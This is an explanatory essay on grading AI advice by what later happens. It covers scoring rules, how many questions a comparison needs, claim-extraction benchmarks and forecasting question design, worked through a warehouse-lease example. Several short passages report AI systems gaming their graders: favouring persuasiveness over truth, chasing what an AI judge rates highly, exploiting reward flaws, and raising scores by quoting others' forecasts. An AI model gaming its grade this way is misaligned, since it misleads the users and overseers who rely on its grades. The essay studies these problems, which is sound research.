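# Grading Open-Ended AI Advice When No Clear Outcome Settles It

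## What it takes to grade advice by what happens

AI systems now give a lot of open-ended advice to people considering a career change, companies deciding where to invest, and officials timing a reform. Much of this advice concerns events years away, and no authority will mark it right or wrong on a set date. To grade it by what happens, someone has to find the parts that events can confirm or refute, wait for the events, and score the adviser on the result. Users can consult these grades to decide how far to trust a system, and developers can use them in training to reward a model for advice that scores well.

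Advice is a recommendation about what somebody should do, usually with reasons. A claim is a statement within the advice that could be true or false, and a forecast is a claim about the future, ideally with a probability. Before a forecast can be graded, someone has to write *resolution criteria*, which specify what counts as each outcome, by when, and according to which source. *Resolution* is the decision, after the fact, about what the outcome was. The *resolver* is the person, panel or program that applies the criteria, and a *resolution oracle* is a source that people trust as a record of what happened, such as an official statistic or a court record. If the question is whether Dutch unemployment will pass 5% next year, the national statistics office is the oracle, and a short program that reads its figures can be the resolver.

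*Outcome-based supervision* trains a model on what happened rather than on how good its answer looked. The usual alternative is a judge, either a person or another model, who reads the answer and rates it immediately. A judge can rate anything, including the parts of an answer that no event will ever settle, but can only reward what is visible in the answer. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a training process which rewards what people find helpful "could easily optimize for persuasiveness rather than truth-tracking". Model judges have a similar weakness. Reviewing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression,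 though it is the failure one would expect. A persuasive answer has less influence on a grade based on outcomes. Such grades still require some judgment, since the resolver who decides what happened is often a person or a model too, but the resolver has a much narrower question to decide.

The most successful form of training on checkable results has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. Math and code suit the method because, according to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, they give unambiguous rewards, whereas training on human preferences can lead a model to exploit flaws in the grading.

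### The Rotterdam warehouse

Suppose the owner of an import firm asks an AI system whether to sign a long lease on a warehouse near the port of Rotterdam, and it replies: "Hold off on the Rotterdam warehouse. Port congestion will get much worse over the next few years, and firms that sign long leases now will regret it."

"Hold off" is a recommendation, so it can't be true or false. The rest of the reply contains two forecasts, and both are hard to grade as worded. "Port congestion" could mean the hours that ships wait for a berth, the days that containers sit on the quay or the line of trucks at the gate, and these may not rise and fall together. "Much worse" has no threshold. A question writer can fix the wording, but any single measure will leave out some of what the adviser meant.

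Grading advice by what happens also takes time. If the advice concerns "the next few years", which might mean two or five, the model will probably be out of service by the time a developer can grade it. The grade would come too late to warn the model's users, and it would be weak evidence about a successor with different training.

If the owner holds off, nobody can observe how her lease would have turned out. Whether she would regret signing also depends on what she wants, and no statistics office publishes data on such regret. A firm short of cash may regret ten years of fixed rent, while a firm whose customers punish late deliveries may be glad of guaranteed space at the same rent and with the same port congestion.

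A forecast can also be correct when the recommendation based on it is wrong. Congestion could make storage near the port scarcer and push rents up, which would leave firms that locked in today's rent better off. A grader who scored only the congestion forecast would then reward bad advice.

Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and names five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Unlike a coding problem, the warehouse reply as written has none of them. Adding a measure, a threshold, a date and a probability to its congestion claim would supply some of them. People could agree on the answer, the probability would allow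 ranking by degree, and once the date had passed, one outcome could be used to score stored forecasts from any number of models. Graders would still have to wait for the outcome, and it would still be a noisy measure of quality.

### Scoring a probability

Let *q* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is (*q* − *o*)², so lower is better. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened; it is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. For the Brier score one line shows it. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

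*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *q* = *p*. For the log score, the expected value *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) has slope *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If a developer penalized the plain distance between *q* and *o* instead of its square, then with a true chance of 70%, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is lowest when the model says 100%. A model trained on that score would learn to overstate its confidence.

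The two proper scores penalize confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The same forecast gets a log score of −4.6, and the log score falls without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. So a single wrongly resolved question can worsen a forecaster's score far more under the log score.

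The proof also assumes that the resolver makes no mistakes. Under a proper score, the best report is the chance that the resolver will record a "yes", and errors can make that differ from the chance of the event. If the resolver records a "no" for one in ten events that occur, and never records a "yes" for an event that doesn't, the best report for an event with a 70% chance is 63%. A model trained on this score would learn to predict what the resolver records, including its errors.

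### How many questions it takes

Even with perfect resolution, one outcome provides very little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster leads by 0.07. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster trails by 0.13. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The standard deviation on a single question is about 0.09, nine times the average advantage.

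Averaging over *n* independent questions shrinks that spread to 0.09/√*n*, so the gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors at about 340 questions. Even then, the gap a grader actually measures has only about an even chance of being that large, and an 80% chance takes roughly 680 questions. The log score does not help, since it needs about 350 questions to reach two standard errors in the same comparison. In general, when one forecaster reports the true chance *p* and the other is off by *d*, the Brier comparison needs 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions to reach two standard errors, which here means 84 for an error of 20 points and more than 1,300 for an error of 5 points.

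Independence matters because a hundred questions about congestion, rents and delays at Rotterdam may all depend on one dock strike or one tariff. They would then provide far less evidence than a hundred independent questions. Adding questions also doesn't correct a fault they all share, such as covering only what official statistics measure.

### The dispute over work that is hard to verify

How much this matters depends on what happens to abilities that nobody can score quickly. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, written for lay readers, Toner asks roughly where, beyond math and coding, a computer can grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in those areas will spill over into others. Some people fear that there are few such areas and that the gains won't spill over far. AI would then improve fastest where feedback is quick and lag in strategy and philosophy, which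 people may need most when deciding how to use AI's other abilities.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in 2026 by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, explains why the lag might be large. When a task is easy to check, developers can train on it, and the model can write tests while it works and keep fixing its output until it passes, so a bad decision along the way seldom ruins the result. The researcher estimated that on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, models could handle jobs about 20 times longer than on a standard test suite, up from the factor of four the researcher had expected. The researcher also wrote that models' taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly.

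Later measurements are consistent with this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but judgment trailed coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

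Two tests of "research taste" allow a sharper comparison. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, kept 92 pairs with confident and clearly separated ratings, and checked whether models preferred the same proposal in each pair. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored experiments by their results instead of by opinion. Models and human experts designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, a separate AI wrote the code, and a program did the scoring. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline, reaching equal scores with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn note that they chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. The contrast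 fits the fear, but the tests also differ in that *TasteVal* lets a model try something, look at the result and revise, while *TASTE* asks for an immediate judgment, as the warehouse owner does.

If the lag is real, it could slow AI progress considerably. *AI Takeoff*, a forum post by ronbodkin (2026), models AI research with a separate skill for judging whether a measured gain has real value. In the model, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027 if that skill improves as fast as other research taste, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that speed. The slower speed is an assumption, so the post is evidence of how much a lag could matter, but not that the lag exists.

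Lukas Finnveden is more hopeful in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), though he grants that building technology typically has better feedback loops than understanding the world, and he expects no ground truth to train on for forecasts beyond about a year. He proposes starting with what can be checked. AI systems would write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news. People would use forecasts over one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument tend to be right, then apply those findings when judging longer forecasts. He wants humans to be able to read the findings, such as "arguments from analogy do badly", because a lesson that nobody understands is hard to extend sensibly to a new time horizon. He would also have a red team make the AI subtly misleading, to test whether the people it advises notice.

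Gooen (2025) argues more broadly, in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, that developers can test strategic ability through forecasting, through strategy games, and by asking a model to predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. Gooen also lists lighter checks, such as looking for contradictions and factual errors, and demanding detailed reasons for surprising claims. On the warehouse reply, these lighter checks could catch a wrong figure for current rents, but they would not settle whether to sign. Gooen adds that human strategists face the same shortage of feedback, and that models already do well at parts of coding that no test fully captures, such as elegance and maintainability. The coding example has held up only partly, since Redwood Research found that the code from its large autonomous projects was low quality and that taste was often the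 main bottleneck.

Another reply is that people may be mistaking slow progress for no progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models could reproduce a published AI safety experiment and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. METR's "not one useful" is also a pass-or-fail verdict, so it could hide similar progress. However, the experiment had a right answer that someone could break into 14 parts, and it isn't obvious how to break down a good decision about a lease in the same way.

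The two sides disagree mostly about whether skill learned on questions that resolve carries over to questions that do not. The researcher at Redwood Research thinks taste does not currently generalize well between domains, and also ranks tasks in three tiers: those a model can check for itself as it works, those developers can check but the model cannot, and those that are hard for anyone to check. The researcher has the impression that the drop from the first tier to the second is much larger than the drop from the second to the third. Forecasts that resolve later belong in the second tier, because the model cannot look up the answer when it gives the advice. If the ranking holds outside software, where it was formed, turning advice into resolvable questions would move it from the third tier to the second and so recover the smaller part of what made coding progress so fast.

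## Benchmark tests of tools that extract checkable claims

The first step in grading advice is to find the statements that could prove true or false. Developers can use a language model for this step, called *claim extraction*, in which the model splits a text into separate statements that a checker can judge one at a time. Most of the tools come from fact-checking, and they work fairly well for catching a chatbot's false statements about the past and present. But advice consists largely of recommendations and forecasts, and the leading tools have rules for removing both.

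FActScore, an early tool from 2023, split biographies into "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information. It could treat every statement as checkable because a biography is mostly dates, places and jobs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that FActScore's extraction method did not suit other subjects. SAFE (2024) covered other subjects, but critics found that its relevance check also removed many verifiable claims. VeriScore (2024) reads neighboring sentences and extracts only claims that the model judges verifiable. The designers of tools for open-ended answers had to decide what counts as checkable, and they wrote that decision into the prompts.

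### How Claimify extracts a claim

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that takes a question and a long answer and processes each sentence of the answer in up to three stages.

*Selection* picks out sentences with checkable content. The model reads each sentence together with the user's question and up to five sentences on either side, then keeps the sentence, drops it, or trims it to its verifiable part. In a sentence about an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model kept the number and cut "mind blowing". The model judges each sentence three times, and the sentence advances only if at least two runs find something verifiable.

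In *disambiguation*, Claimify looks for sentences with more than one plausible reading. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy it is, or which year. The grammar can also be ambiguous. "AI has advanced clean energy and farming at two companies" could mean both at each company or one at each. The test is whether a group of readers, shown the question and the surrounding text, would probably agree on one reading. If so, the model rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even when other parts are clear and checkable. Metropolitansky and Larson believe that no earlier extractor did this. The rule loses some claims, but it keeps a grader from scoring an adviser on something the adviser may not have meant.

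*Decomposition* splits what remains into single claims and adds the context each needs to stand alone. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark what the model inferred, which is less reliable than what the sentence states.

### What the Claimify tests measured

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with several other extraction tools on three measures. They ran every tool with GPT-4o on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot.

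*Entailment* means that if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true. *Coverage* means that the claims capture everything verifiable and leave out the rest. The researchers scored coverage by sentence, against labels from three human annotators, and by element, a smaller piece of information within a sentence.

Broadly, a claim failed the test of context if the context it left out would have changed the verdict or the grounds for it. For example, a tool might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric cars. A fact-checker might then find Smith opposing regulation of AI and wrongly mark the claim false. To test each claim, a model wrote a second version with as much context as possible, a program searched the web separately for evidence on both versions, and a model judged whether the evidence supported them.

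| Tool | Claims that follow from the source | Sentences sorted correctly | Elements handled correctly | Claims with enough context (Google Search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 91.8% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 65.0% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 63.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

(DnD is a 2024 extractor that splits claims and adds context in a single prompt.)

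Entailment is close to solved, and Claimify's score of 99% tied with VeriScore's. Claimify leads mainly in coverage. The annotators found factual claims in 63% of the sentences, so a tool that extracted something from every sentence would classify 63% of them correctly. SAFE and DnD extracted too much and did little better than that. VeriScore extracted too little, finding claims in only 68% of the sentences that had them, compared with 94% for Claimify. About a fifth of each tool's claims failed the test for context, where Claimify's lead over VeriScore was not statistically significant when the program searched with Bing instead of Google.

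The coverage figures don't measure how many claims Claimify misses because of its refusal rule. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded the sentences that Claimify had refused to disambiguate, since nobody knows what the last stage would have extracted from them. These sentences, along with fragments and other invalid sentences, made up 9% of the total.

### DecMetrics and newer extractors

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, concentrates on the splitting step and proposes three automatic scores for it. *Completeness* is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the extracted claims taken together support the original text. *Correctness* is the share of extracted claims that the original supports. *Semantic entropy* penalizes repetition. The classifier groups claims that overlap in meaning into clusters, and the score is

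−Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*),

where *P*(*C*) is the share of claims in cluster *C*. With natural logarithms, four distinct claims score about 1.39 and four paraphrases of one claim score 0. A tool needs to do well on all three. Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, had by far the highest entropy in the tests, at 2.6, but the original text supported only 11% of its claims.

Huang built the training data by having a model repeatedly split the Wikipedia summaries of 180 subjects until nothing could be split further. Huang then trained a small extractor, DecModel, using the sum of the three scores as the reward. Its largest version reached 93.7% completeness and 99.0% correctness, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for Qwen3-32B, a general model about 40 times its size. But the reward made little difference. The same extractor already had 93.7% completeness and 98.9% correctness before that stage of training,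 which noticeably raised only its entropy, from 0.25 to 0.28. Huang also used the same metrics both to reward the extractor and to evaluate it.

A harder test is whether splitting a text into claims helps a fact-checker reach the right verdict. Huang tested seven automatic checkers, and all were less accurate when given DecModel's claims instead of the unsplit text. The best fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the loss to the rule for combining verdicts, under which a text passes only if every part passes. If a checker is right about each true claim 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass a true text with five claims only 77% of the time. The same problem affects anyone who splits a long forecast into parts and requires all of them to come true.

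Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, got better results by training the extractor using feedback from a fixed fact-checking model. They first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a larger one. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, for meeting a checklist of quality criteria, and for claims that led the fact-checking model to the right verdict. Averaged over six test settings, verdicts based on its claims scored 71.8% on macro-F1, a measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. VeriScore's prompt reached 69.8% and FActScore's 65.5%. The older tools made some basic errors. From a sentence about Harrison Ford's birth, FActScore produced the claim "July is a month", and VeriScore produced a claim that his father, rather than his mother, was a former radio actress.

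In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the imitation stage and the checklist, and rewarded the model only for formatting and the checker's success. The model learned to split answers less. On answers unlike its training data, its score fell to 64.9%, below the untrained model's 68.6%. It had adapted to one checker, and an extractor trained on resolved outcomes could likewise adapt to its particular resolver.

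On messier text, extractors tend to miss claims more often than they invent them. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) reports high precision but only moderate recall on political tweets. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from scientific peer reviews, is closer to advice because reviews mix facts with recommendations and opinions. Its builders used a small model, Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.707 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The model's precision was 0.889, which implies that it missed roughly two claims in five. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 on F1, but cost and usage limits ruled it out for bulk work.

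### How the prompts treat predictions and advice

Claimify's selection prompt includes examples of sentences with nothing to extract, such as "Technological progress should be inclusive" and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". In Metropolitansky and Larson's published results, the model dropped a tip to use public transportation because it was a recommendation. It also dropped a sentence saying that a medical technology "could revolutionize transplantation". It kept the list of threats from a sentence about threatened organisms but cut the warning that the organisms might not survive much longer.

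The human annotators applied the same standard. Under their guidelines, opinion, speculation and advice are unverifiable, and an answer made up entirely of advice or speculation may contain no factual claims. So Claimify's 91.8% measures agreement with labels that exclude advice. An extractor that kept the recommendations and speculative forecasts would have scored lower.

Magomere and colleagues instruct their model to exclude suggestions, normative opinions and unattributed speculation, but to count statements of the form "X predicts Y" as verifiable even if Y is speculative. Claimify's prompt has a similar exception, and leaves "Some economists anticipate the new regulation will immediately double production costs" intact. A fact-checker who receives that claim will check whether economists said so, not whether costs doubled. The extracted claims therefore include forecasts that an adviser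 attributes to others but omit the adviser's own. If a developer used a score based on these claims in training, a model could raise its grade by quoting other people's forecasts and making none of its own.

Other prompts are looser. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) counts any assertion that could be true or false and favors extracting too much over extracting too little. A forecast qualifies, though "other" is the only listed claim type that fits it (the rest are factual, numerical, historical and definition). The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy up to ten factual claims exactly as written and doesn't separately test whether anyone could verify them. By contrast, *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a five-step procedure that ends with the model checking and revising each claim for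 "concrete, objective verifiability". Even if a forecast is extracted, a checker that can answer only "supported" or "not supported" will probably mark it unsupported, since evidence of the outcome doesn't exist yet.

These rules are reasonable for fact-checking, since nobody can look up next year's rents. But if a developer reuses such a tool to grade advice, the tool removes the core of the advice at the first step and passes on only the background facts. The grade could therefore be high without measuring whether the advice was good.

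### The warehouse reply, step by step

Applying Claimify's rules by hand to the reply that the import firm's owner received gives a fair idea of what would survive.

Selection removes "Hold off on the Rotterdam warehouse" because it is a recommendation. It should also remove the claim that firms signing long leases now "will regret it", which is speculation about how they will feel. The forecast in the same sentence, that port congestion "will get much worse over the next few years", is harder to classify. The rules exclude speculation, but their examples of it contain hedges such as "could", while this forecast uses "will". The forecast is also broad, which makes removal more likely. Claimify will most likely label both sentences of the reply "No verifiable claims" and return nothing.

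If the forecast gets through, it goes to the disambiguation stage. The previous sentence identifies the port as Rotterdam, but "the next few years" has no starting date. Claimify rejected a sentence about solar power in part because it contained "10 years from now" and neither the question nor the context gave the current year. A developer could avoid this problem by putting the date in the question. "Much worse" is not a problem, because vagueness does not count as ambiguity under the prompt.

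Decomposition would then return something like "Port congestion [at Rotterdam] will get much worse over the next few years [from December 2026]." This claim stands alone and follows from the source, so it would pass the entailment test. It would also do well on Huang's metrics, which compare claims with the original text and don't measure whether anyone could check them. But a question writer would still have to add a measure and a threshold.

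If the reply had also mentioned that rents near the port rose last year, that statement would probably have passed every stage once it was clear which year was meant. The grade for the whole reply would then have been based on a fact that the owner could have looked up herself.

### Tools that look for predictions

A few people have built extractors specifically for forecasts. *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo imagined the next five years of AI. The tester had found 33 predictions by hand in the chapters on 2022 to 2024. The model returned 29, and the tester judged 23 of them (79%) valid, including two that the tester had missed. The model therefore found about two-thirds of the 35 known predictions (the tester's 33 plus those two). The test used only one essay and one judge, and current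 models may well do better than o3-mini, which is now old. The tester had not tried texts with less explicit predictions, which would include most advice.

The errors are more informative than the totals. The model merged several forecasts into one and missed some that were hedged or negative, such as a statement that AIs would not cleverly deceive people. It also invented deadlines, turning a passage about China's plans for Taiwan in the chapter on 2024 into a prediction for 2030. It may have been following instructions when it did this. In a prompt for the same task, jonnyspicer tells the model to choose a reasonable year if the text gives none, and to leave out predictions that are too vague to evaluate. Under those instructions, the model would either leave out the congestion forecast or give it a deadline such as 2029, in which case the adviser's grade would depend on a date the adviser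 never gave.

A simpler approach is to train a classifier to find sentences about the future. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) used a language model trained on 6,800 hand-labeled sentences to pick out 9,540 such sentences. Such a classifier could replace Claimify's selection step when the text is advice. It would keep the congestion forecast, but also plans and hopes, which someone would have to separate from the forecasts later.

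Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested how much an extractor can recover when the writer has been asked for predictions. An AI agent wrote notes on planned changes to machine-learning models, explaining what each change would do. An extractor then tried to fill in a card with six slots:

- the direction of the effect
- a number or range
- an intermediate sign to watch for
- the conditions under which the change should help
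- a result that would count against the explanation
- a counterfactual

Each entry on a card needed an exact supporting quotation from the note. When the agent was prompted to include content for these entries, 87 of 144 notes produced valid responses, 66 produced cards with at least one entry, and 20 produced complete cards. Without that prompting, 1 note in 144 produced a complete card.

The figure of 20 understates what the notes contained. Of the 78 empty cards, 57 came from extraction attempts that produced no valid response, so those cards don't show that the notes lacked predictions. Still, fewer than a quarter of the 87 valid responses were complete. The warehouse reply would fill the direction slot and perhaps little else.

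In a separate experiment, Ning and colleagues had the agent fill in the six slots itself. It completed 59 of 60 cards, compared with none of 60 when it wrote its proposals in the ordinary way. The two experiments differed in their tasks and settings, so the slots may not account for the whole improvement. A developer who wants gradable advice may do better to ask the adviser for a measure, a date and a probability at the start than to search the text for them afterwards.

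Complete cards could still contain poor forecasts. Of the 111 proposals in that experiment that stated a direction, 109 predicted an improvement. The 111 stated directions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement. The agent also gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time, but only 33 of 59 (56%) did.

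## How question writers make a vague claim resolvable

At best, an extractor would turn the warehouse reply into "Port congestion at Rotterdam will get much worse over the next few years from December 2026." Nobody can grade that claim until a writer turns it into a question with resolution criteria, a step called *operationalization*. Most of the practical knowledge about how to do this comes from forecasting platforms, whose users compete for points or money and complain when a question turns out to be unclear.

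### What a resolvable question contains

*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which has an AI forecasting tool, points out that the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" is ambiguous. For a driverless taxi company, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these would come months apart. The question writer has to pick one event, name the document that would prove it, and set a deadline.

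Together, the forecasting platform Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* and its help pages describe five things that a good question needs. The first two are a threshold, with units, that separates the outcomes and a deadline with a time zone. The question also needs a named source that publishes the figure regularly and should still exist when the question resolves, and a fallback in case it doesn't. The fifth is a rule for what happens if events take a turn that the writer didn't foresee. If a source shuts down and the question has no fallback, Metaculus staff try to find an equivalent.

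Some questions still end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them, or when one of the question's assumptions failed. Forecasters get no score in either case.

Writers can catch many faults early with the Clairvoyance Test, which Metaculus credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who read it could say definitively whether its criteria had been met. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries now seldom declare war and may call their invasions "special military operations".

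Other faults are easier to miss. Some questions have a clear way to resolve "yes" but none to resolve "no", so they can realistically end only in "yes" or annulment. Sometimes the event has already happened. Metaculus once ran a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, and later learned that Facebook already had one. Questions can also take too long to resolve, so Metaculus rejects those that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes unless they are important enough. FutureSearch suggests a simple check after the forecasts come in. If the forecasters used their reasoning to work out what the question means, the criteria were too loose.

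### How questions go wrong

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, Rethink Priorities, 2021) sorts bad questions into three overlapping categories: ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing*, part of the AI Forecasting Dictionary, lists narrower failures, most of which fit into the first two categories.

An *ambiguous* question can be read in more than one way. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, they could not tell what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant. One candidate for the restaurant was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. They brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still not certain of it.

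Parallel Forecast reserves "ambiguity" for terms with several meanings, such as "AGI", and uses "underspecification" for criteria that leave out a possible case. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article found that the software was better in a few settings and worse in most others, the criteria would not determine how the question resolves.

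A *misaligned* question is clear but measures something other than what the asker cares about. For example, the exchange Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and the contract's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm it, so the contract resolved "no".

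Parallel Forecast describes two ways a resolvable question can miss what its writer wanted to learn. In a *spurious resolution*, an event fits the question's wording but not its intention. A question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to track political conflict, would resolve "yes" if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. A *trivial pathway* is a cause that determines the answer but has little to do with the subject. The date of the first superhuman AI player of the video game Angry Birds may depend mainly on whether anyone competent tries to build one, since few researchers seem interested. A forecaster could do well on that question by following researchers' plans, without knowing what makes the game hard for AI.

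A poorly chosen threshold can also make a question useless. Nobody learns much from asking whether the world will spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2020, but Parallel Forecast suggested thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been informative.

*Uncompelling* questions are sound but too dull to attract forecasters. AI systems will answer them anyway, but a developer who wants human forecasts for comparison may struggle to get them.

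Gil also considers whom misalignment harms. If forecasters foresee the gap, they predict the criteria, and the asker gets the wrong information. If they don't, the asker gets useful forecasts, but the forecasters lose points or money. In the missile case, traders seem to have predicted the launch itself, so the loss fell on them. Training a model on such questions would probably shift the harm to the asker over time, because each such resolution would reward the model for predicting the department's silence.

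### Rigor against relevance

A writer can avoid most of these faults by choosing subjects that official statistics already cover, but those may not be the subjects that matter. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly, but it is debatable how much they bear on long-run risks. The questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. They recommend a portfolio that includes both kinds of question.

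Research on forecasting has the same bias. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues note in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that this research is effectively limited to clearly expressed forecasts, so what researchers know about forecasting skill comes mostly from the more rigorous forecasts. Commercial incentives add to this bias. After the United States seized Venezuela's president, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* listed questions that prediction markets could usefully address, such as whether the act would weaken international law in some meaningful way. It suggested that the obstacles to resolving these questions could be overcome, but that market operators had little reason to try while sports betting paid so well.

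The trade-off is more severe for some questions than for others. Gil points out that credible news organizations report the winner of a presidential election so accurately that a question can safely rely on their reports. The difficulty arises when nobody records what the asker cares about, as with the lease.

### Bundles of proxy questions

Question writers most often replace one unresolvable question with several *proxy questions*. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", Metaculus suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP.

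The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes how to break a strategic question into forecast questions. The writer lists the drivers that influence the strategic question, then finds signals for each driver, meaning events or figures that show which way it is moving. The signals become forecast questions, and analysts then combine the forecasts into a view of the strategic question. For the warehouse, the strategic question is whether to sign, the drivers might be delays, rents and the firm's need for space, and a signal for delays might be how many hours ships wait.

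Karger and colleagues want proxy indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that each adds information. They also propose arranging questions in *conditional trees*, in which forecasters estimate the probability of a later event separately for each answer to an earlier question. They compare trees by an "evidence ratio", the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch. In an invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 if AI does well on a programming test by 2030, and 10% if it does not. If the earlier question is instead whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the chance is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

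Another measure is the *value of information*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the main question. Let *p* be the current probability of the main event, *r* the chance that the proxy resolves "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the probabilities of the main event after a "yes" and a "no". Then

VOI = *H*(*p*) − *r* *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *r*) *H*(*p*₀), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

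Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that holding off is right, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. She gives a congestion proxy a 40% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 65%, and a "no" would lower it to 40%. On average, learning the answer would reduce her uncertainty by 0.044 bits, so more than 95% of it would remain even though the congestion question is perfectly resolvable.

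Well-chosen proxy questions can be much more informative than popular ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, what events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters how much each question would shift their views. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two platforms (*p* = 0.025). But the group of raters was small, and the ratings measure how far they expected to change their minds, which may differ from how closely a question tracks the risk. The method also took a lot of labor.

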